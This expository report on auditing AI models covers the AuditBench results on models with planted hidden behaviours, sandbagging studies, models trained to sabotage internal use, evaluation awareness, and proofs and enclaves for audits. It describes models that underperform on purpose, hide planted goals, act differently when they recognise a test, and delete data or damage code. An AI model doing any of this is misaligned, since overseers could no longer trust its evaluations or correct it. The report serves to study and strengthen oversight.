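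A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, was less favourable to testing from outside. It used ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests to hide what they could do. According to Sheshadri's group, black-box access was not enough to identify them. Some methods that read a model's internal activity looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming on purpose. Because there was only one team of auditors, the researchers could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

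### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AI agents can replace the human teams because an agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used agents to investigate the Marks group's model. AuditBench then extended the method to many models.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2), all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

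The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
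|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with only some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. No tool of either kind raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

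A tool that worked well for one behaviour could be no help with another. Using chat alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. A white-box tool that describes a model's internal activity in words raised this to 14, and the best black-box tools did slightly better. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped there, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in most runs.

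More access can make an auditor worse, because extra evidence can mislead. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, a white-box tool found signs of programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests. The agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

These results are weaker evidence against white-box audits than they appear. Haiku 4.5 was only a modestly capable auditor even when the benchmark came out, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. Some of the "black-box" methods also require more access than a commercial chatbot may give its customers, such as choosing the first words of its answers or removing the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A developer could give auditors this access without showing them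 the weights, and AuditBench suggests that doing so would be well worthwhile.

The scoring was also generous. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could make nine false accusations and still succeed. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could delay a product or damage a company's reputation. Experiments should include models with no planted flaw so researchers can count false alarms.

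Researchers who plant flaws in a test model should also stop an AI auditor from cheating. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models through a calculator that returned only their outputs. The researchers had hidden the flaws inside the calculator, so they logged every call and read those in which the auditor tried to look inside it instead of querying the model.

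Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers implanted a behaviour, and that tools that reveal planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Sheshadri's group suspects that planted flaws are easier to find, because the training that implants them changes a small, readable part of the model. The success rates above are therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how often an auditor would find a real problem.

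### What the weights add

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits, largely because an auditor cannot use some techniques through a chat window.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any wording will make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. With black-box access, the auditor has to try one wording after another. With the weights, a computer can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and use it to choose changes that make such an answer more likely. This search is usually faster and more reliable, so if it finds no failure, the auditor has better evidence that the model is safe.

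The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Safety training may make a model refuse certain questions without removing its ability to answer them. If a dangerous ability returns after brief fine-tuning, the auditor learns that the model never lost it. This test matters most if somebody might steal the weights, or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

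Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the auditor's questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

AuditBench found that the best black-box tools did better than the white-box ones, but this does not refute the argument. Its white-box tools read or steered the model's internal activity, and the agent could not fine-tune the models, read their training data or use gradients to search for failures. In practice, an auditor with the weights would also have all the black-box tools. The benchmark does weaken the hope that looking inside a model will reveal its faults without much further work.

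Supporters of process audits reply that an auditor can answer most compliance questions from records and interviews, without the weights. This is correct, and Casper's group would not object, since it also considers outside-the-box access essential.

The reply works less well for the few questions that matter most. For example, an auditor needs to test a model to check the developer's claim that it cannot help a novice make a weapon. Black-box access may be enough if the failure is common and the model doesn't hide it.

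There is also a middle option, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface, including fine-tuning and methods that use gradients, but they cannot copy the weights, which stay on the developer's computers. This addresses much of the concern about theft, though a developer would still need to guard against an auditor who extracts secrets piece by piece.

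### Three million clean tests

Simple arithmetic shows how much an auditor can learn from outside. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. If the auditor draws *n* requests at random and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is about e^(−*pn*), where *p* is the failure rate. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. An auditor who sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The accountant's sample of 59 clean payments follows the same rule, since 3/59 is about 5%.

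After 300 tests with no failures, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so the auditor would need about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were rude answers, but it could be disastrous if they were working recipes for a pathogen.

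The cost of the tests varies just as widely. At a tenth of a cent each, three million short answers cost \$3,000. The same number of AI agent tasks at \$2 each would cost \$6 million, and the agent may need hours for each task.

Someone must also recognize the failures. Three million answers are too many for people to read carefully, so the auditor would probably use another AI model to grade them. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the auditor needs 3.75 million tests to support the same conclusion. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have to check about 300 false alarms.

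The tests must also be independent. An auditor could produce three million questions by rewording 1,000 originals 3,000 times each. But if a failure depends on a question's subject and not its wording, the reworded questions are closer to 1,000 tests than to three million. The auditor could then rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule applies only to the kind of requests the auditor sampled. Suppose the auditor's three million questions are all in English, but 1% of real requests are in a language for which the model had little safety training. If the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000. The auditor would report a limit of one in a million, which is ten times too low, and more tests in English would not correct it.

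A model may also misbehave only in certain settings. Anthropic tested its own auditors on three models it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them internally but generally not elsewhere. An outside auditor with an ordinary customer account could have run millions of tests and seen almost nothing. An auditor therefore needs to know where the company uses a model as well as how to query it.

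Even the auditor's name can affect how a model responds. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), published by the research group Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how models respond to different users. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's e-mail address. They invented or collected details for 280 users in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave the model the same tasks under each name.

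With the well-known AI people, Claude Sonnet 5 reported on average 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it said it would. It also gave itself a lower chance of solving hard problems. Some people had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The made-up colleagues caused smaller shifts in the same direction.

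The pattern extended beyond Claude. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported less confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

Most of these shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues do not consider them obviously harmful. They mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they answered borderline questions, not whether the models would do something dangerous. The study gives auditors a reason to vary the names on their accounts, though it does not show that models behave well for auditors and badly for everyone else. Auditors who use only invented names could miss behaviour that appears only with real, influential people.

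In the main experiment, the models mentioned the user in their written reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, and mentioned that they might be in a test in 1.5%. Older models often mentioned the user more. In the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted. An auditor who searches the reasoning for mentions of the user could easily conclude that the name made no difference.

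### Models that recognize a test

The more serious possibility is that a model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Researchers call the ability to tell *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction *r* of the auditor's tests and never fails on those. The auditor then learns something only from the remaining tests, and the limit on the failure rate in real use rises from 3/*n* to

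3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognizes half the tests, the auditor needs six million clean tests to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. If it recognizes 99%, the auditor needs 300 million. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tests is enough. The auditor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, and the formula assumes that the model is no better at recognizing the tests on which it would have failed. Those may be the easiest to recognize, because a test designed to elicit misbehavior often looks contrived.

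Current models' reasoning fairly often includes remarks that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for such remarks in Astra's reasoning for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It found them in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because test awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

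The problem appears to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the main findings of OpenAI's November 2026 *GPT-6.2 System Card*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but did about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always know when they are being tested. This goes beyond the evidence, because a model can show more signs of awareness and still fail to recognize many tests. But equal scores are less reassuring if the newer model is better at recognizing tests.

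A model may remark that a task looks artificial and still do exactly what it would have done anyway, so awareness of a test does not prove that it is hiding anything. To look for an effect of awareness on behavior, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own past coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious problems than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Astra's better score therefore doesn't seem to come from the cases in which it said it was being tested, though this check cannot detect awareness that a model doesn't express.

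*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes using white-box access to find this silent awareness. Auditors would train a simple program, called a probe, to guess from a model's internal activity whether it is in a test or in real use. If the probe keeps guessing correctly, it would warn auditors that the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests, even if they had never seen the model misbehave. But it would not show that the model uses this information. Auditors would also need examples of real use to train the probe.

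Auditors can also make the tests harder to recognize. OpenAI's replay method starts from real tasks that its staff had given a model and uses another model to simulate the computer's responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. An outside auditor could use the same method only if the developer shared records of real use, which may contain customers' private conversations and the company's secrets.

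## Audits by proof: checking facts about a model without seeing it

An auditor who replays real use of a model needs records that may contain customers' conversations, and one who looks inside the model needs some access to its weights. Two technologies let a developer answer certain questions without showing an outsider the records or the weights. The developer can supply a mathematical proof that a calculation on its secret files gave a particular result, or it can load the model into a sealed part of a computer chip, which runs an agreed test and signs a record of what it ran.

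### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Both methods rely on *commitments*, which are short strings that tie a developer to a file without revealing it. To make one, the developer adds random characters to the file and publishes a hash of the result. If the developer later swapped the file, the hash would no longer match, as with slot machine software. Without the random characters, anyone who suspected that a certain photograph was in the training data could hash the photograph and look for a match.

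A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but not what is in it. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince a reader that a statement about the hidden file's contents is true without revealing anything else about the file.

To produce such a proof, the developer first rewrites its calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. Suppose one step divides 17 by 5 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express the division of *a* by *c*, with rounded answer *b*, as

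2a + c = 2c × b + r

where *r* must be at least 0 and less than 2c. Here the left side is 39 and the right side is 10 × 3 + 9, so the answer 3 passes. A developer who claimed that the answer was 4 would need *r* to be −1, which the rule forbids.

In outline, the developer packs the secret numbers into polynomials, commits to them, and then reveals the polynomials' values at a randomly chosen point. This avoids checking billions of equations one by one, which would be slow and would expose the numbers. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 2^128 points to choose from, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 10^32 of passing. Extra random numbers mask the secret values. The random point can come from a hash of the developer's messages, so the developer can publish the proof as a single file that anyone can check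 later.

### ZkAudit, from training data to answer

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that applies such proofs to both training and auditing:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example. Public random numbers then fix the order in which training will use the examples, because a dishonest developer can plant hidden behaviour through the order alone.
2. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and produces a proof for each step. The proof shows that the developer ran the committed examples through the model, calculated how the weights should change, and changed them accordingly.
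3. The developer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The developer runs the program on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with another proof. This last proof includes the hash of the weights, so the developer cannot answer for a different model.

The researchers tried this on two small models. One was MobileNet v2, an image classifier whose standard version has about 3.5 million parameters (weights), and the other was a film recommender with about a million. Proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds on a rented machine, depending on the numerical precision. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second, and no proof was larger than ten kilobytes. At the slowest rate, one pass through a set of 1,020 flower photographs would take about 93 hours, and training usually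 needs many passes. The researchers trained their models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the whole training.

The audits themselves were mostly cheap. In one, the auditor wanted to know whether the recommender was suppressing a film by ranking it too low. The program compared the film with a random sample of others. The sample sizes match a standard formula,

n = ln(20) / (2ε²)

where *ε* is the margin of error and the estimate has at most a 10% chance of missing by more than that. A margin of five percentage points requires 600 comparisons, which cost \$0.42 to prove, and a margin of one point requires 14,979, which cost \$10.59.

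Checking whether any of the flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's picture cost \$108. The most expensive audit cost \$8,456 and involved training the recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs would alter its recommendations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the \$13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for its financial audit. The comparison makes ZkAudit look better than it should, since a financial audit covers a whole company and the \$8,456 audit addressed a single question about a tiny model.

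### Larger models

Proofs of training are still far from frontier scale. The largest examples in a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, are fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The system behind them, *VeriLoRA* (2025), handles a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Even so, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as doing it. If that ratio held for a three-month training run, the proof would take 250 years on the same computers.

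Fine-tuning proofs could still help an auditor. With the method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer swaps in a training example that the agreed policy does not allow.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test score, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the developer has committed to the finished model, so the developer cannot train the model to answer them. The developer then runs the model on the questions and proves the score.

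Researchers have made faster progress on *inference*, or running a finished model. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters too computationally demanding to be practical. By November, at least two systems could produce them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic released the software as open source, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other system.

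The table compares these systems, which ran on different hardware. The figures for VeriLoRA and for zkLLM, an earlier inference system, come from Xia and colleagues, and those for FlashProve come from Solberg. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step on one image | About 3.5 million | 48 to 328 seconds |
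| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A test score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | A prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 93 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | The next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 |

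These proofs still take much longer to produce than the computation they check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and cost about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But they are not zero-knowledge. Each leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

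Some researchers check only a sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes such proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters, although the largest test was a single run. The spot checks in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) take milliseconds, whereas a full proof for a model with seven billion parameters took 388 seconds. However, each spot check shows the client some of the model's weights.

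The model in the proof can also differ slightly from the model that customers use. AI companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where results vary slightly with the hardware because of rounding. FlashProve and Sable instead prove the output of a copy that uses whole numbers. Sable's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A provider could avoid this mismatch by serving the copy to its customers.

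Song's alternative checks samples of the calculations the server actually did, allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit on skipped computation to a tenth would take 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead, but the auditor has to trust the chip. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The chip also computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can compare this signed statement, called an *attestation*, with the published software to check that the enclave is running the right program.

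In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other. The enclave starts with public software and attests that it is running that software. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in. The auditor does the same with its test program and questions, so the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed record of the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.

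The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversations. It produced 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Based on their prices, the extra cost with the enclave is about 48 times.

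Newer chips should remove much of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version built on secure GPUs could cut it to about five times. Large models need several GPUs at once. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described this as beyond the current technology, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. That makes it plausible to test a large model in an enclave, though not yet to attest to a training run on thousands of chips.

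Security is the larger worry. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that misuse a processor's interrupts or make it read the wrong part of its memory. They rely on encrypted memory to stop attackers with physical access to the machine, but the second kind of attack, BadRAM, works by tampering with a memory module. A developer that ran the audit in its own data centre would have physical access to the chip, so an independent cloud provider would be a better host. The parties could also repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model.

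*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware, sampled proofs for heavy traffic, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. This seems sensible at current prices.

### An auditor in a box

Schnabl's enclave runs a fixed test, but many audit questions require someone to read untidy records. A 2026 proposal for an "auditor in a box" puts an open-weight language model inside the enclave to do the reading. The developer and the auditor first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the program code, the exact instructions to the model and the permitted output. For example, the developer might submit its training records, and the box might output only a yes or no on whether the company trained on customers' private messages. At one answer a week, the box could leak at most 52 bits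 in a year, about as much as six or seven letters of text.

The box can be wrong, so the proposal includes an appeal in which the developer submits further evidence to the same enclave. Deliberate deception is harder to handle. Because the model is public, a developer could practise on its own copy until it found a sentence to hide in the records that made the model answer "no". The developer also chooses which records to submit. The proposal therefore keeps a human auditor, who visits regularly to check that the box still receives the company's real data and to look for new questions. The box can repeat an auditor's checks between visits, but it could not replace the visits.

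### Is the model from March still running in June?

Suppose an outside institute tests a chatbot in March, and a hospital that uses it in June wants to know whether it is getting the same model. Under the design by Schnabl and colleagues, this would work as follows:

1. In March, the enclave hashes the weights, runs the institute's tests and publishes a signed record that links the hash to the score.
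2. In June, the developer's server starts up inside another enclave. The server software fetches the March record, hashes the weights that the developer has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ.
3. The hospital's software checks the attestation before it sends a question. Each reply arrives with a signed record that links the question and answer to the model's hash and its March score.

These steps check only the weights, so they would miss a filter that the developer had loosened in May. The server in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) also checks the configuration files before loading the model, and a developer could have it check the filters and the system prompt too.

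Compression causes another problem, because a compressed model has a different hash from the original. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a record linking the two versions. This shows where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

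The developer could use zero-knowledge proofs instead. It would commit to the model in March and to a record of every reply in June. The auditor would then pick replies at random, and the developer would prove that the committed model produced them. If a proof cost 80 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 8% to the computing bill. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 successful proofs would show with 95% confidence that the developer had used another model for fewer than 1% of replies. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, so the auditor would need the optional check of whole replies, which is less strict about which tokens count as correct.

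### Bad tests, undeclared data and other models

A certified score is only as informative as the test that produced it. If the institute's questions were too easy in March, the enclave would still have signed a high score. A model that can detect tests could also detect them inside an enclave.

Claims about training data are even weaker without a proof of training. A frontier developer could commit to a list of its data that leaves out a million pirated books, and the commitment would look normal. ZkAudit prevents this for small models by proving that the final weights came from training on the committed data. The developer could still alter a book enough to get past the similarity check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against deliberately corrupted data and that it reveals the model's architecture.

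These methods also cannot show that a developer has no other model. The hospital could verify every reply it received while the company's own staff used a more dangerous version that nobody had tested. An auditor would need computing records, interviews or a whistleblower to find that version.

The auditor must also know what to ask. The defence expert who read the code of New York's DNA program found a function that the published descriptions had left out. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the laboratory ran its program correctly, including that function, without revealing that the function existed.

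### Prototypes and early use

Companies have begun to use or test parts of this technology, mostly for purposes other than outside audits. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Schnabl and colleagues compare with their own design, lets outsiders inspect the software that handles users' AI requests in order to protect privacy. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, but it demonstrated FlashProve on an open-weight model from Meta, not on Claude. The auditor in a box exists as a public demonstration.

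Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to work with auditors and governments on early trials of the methods needed for the two highest assurance levels in the Brundage proposal. They could start with a modest test of one committed model in an enclave, using questions from a government institute, since Schnabl and colleagues have already demonstrated each step on a small model.
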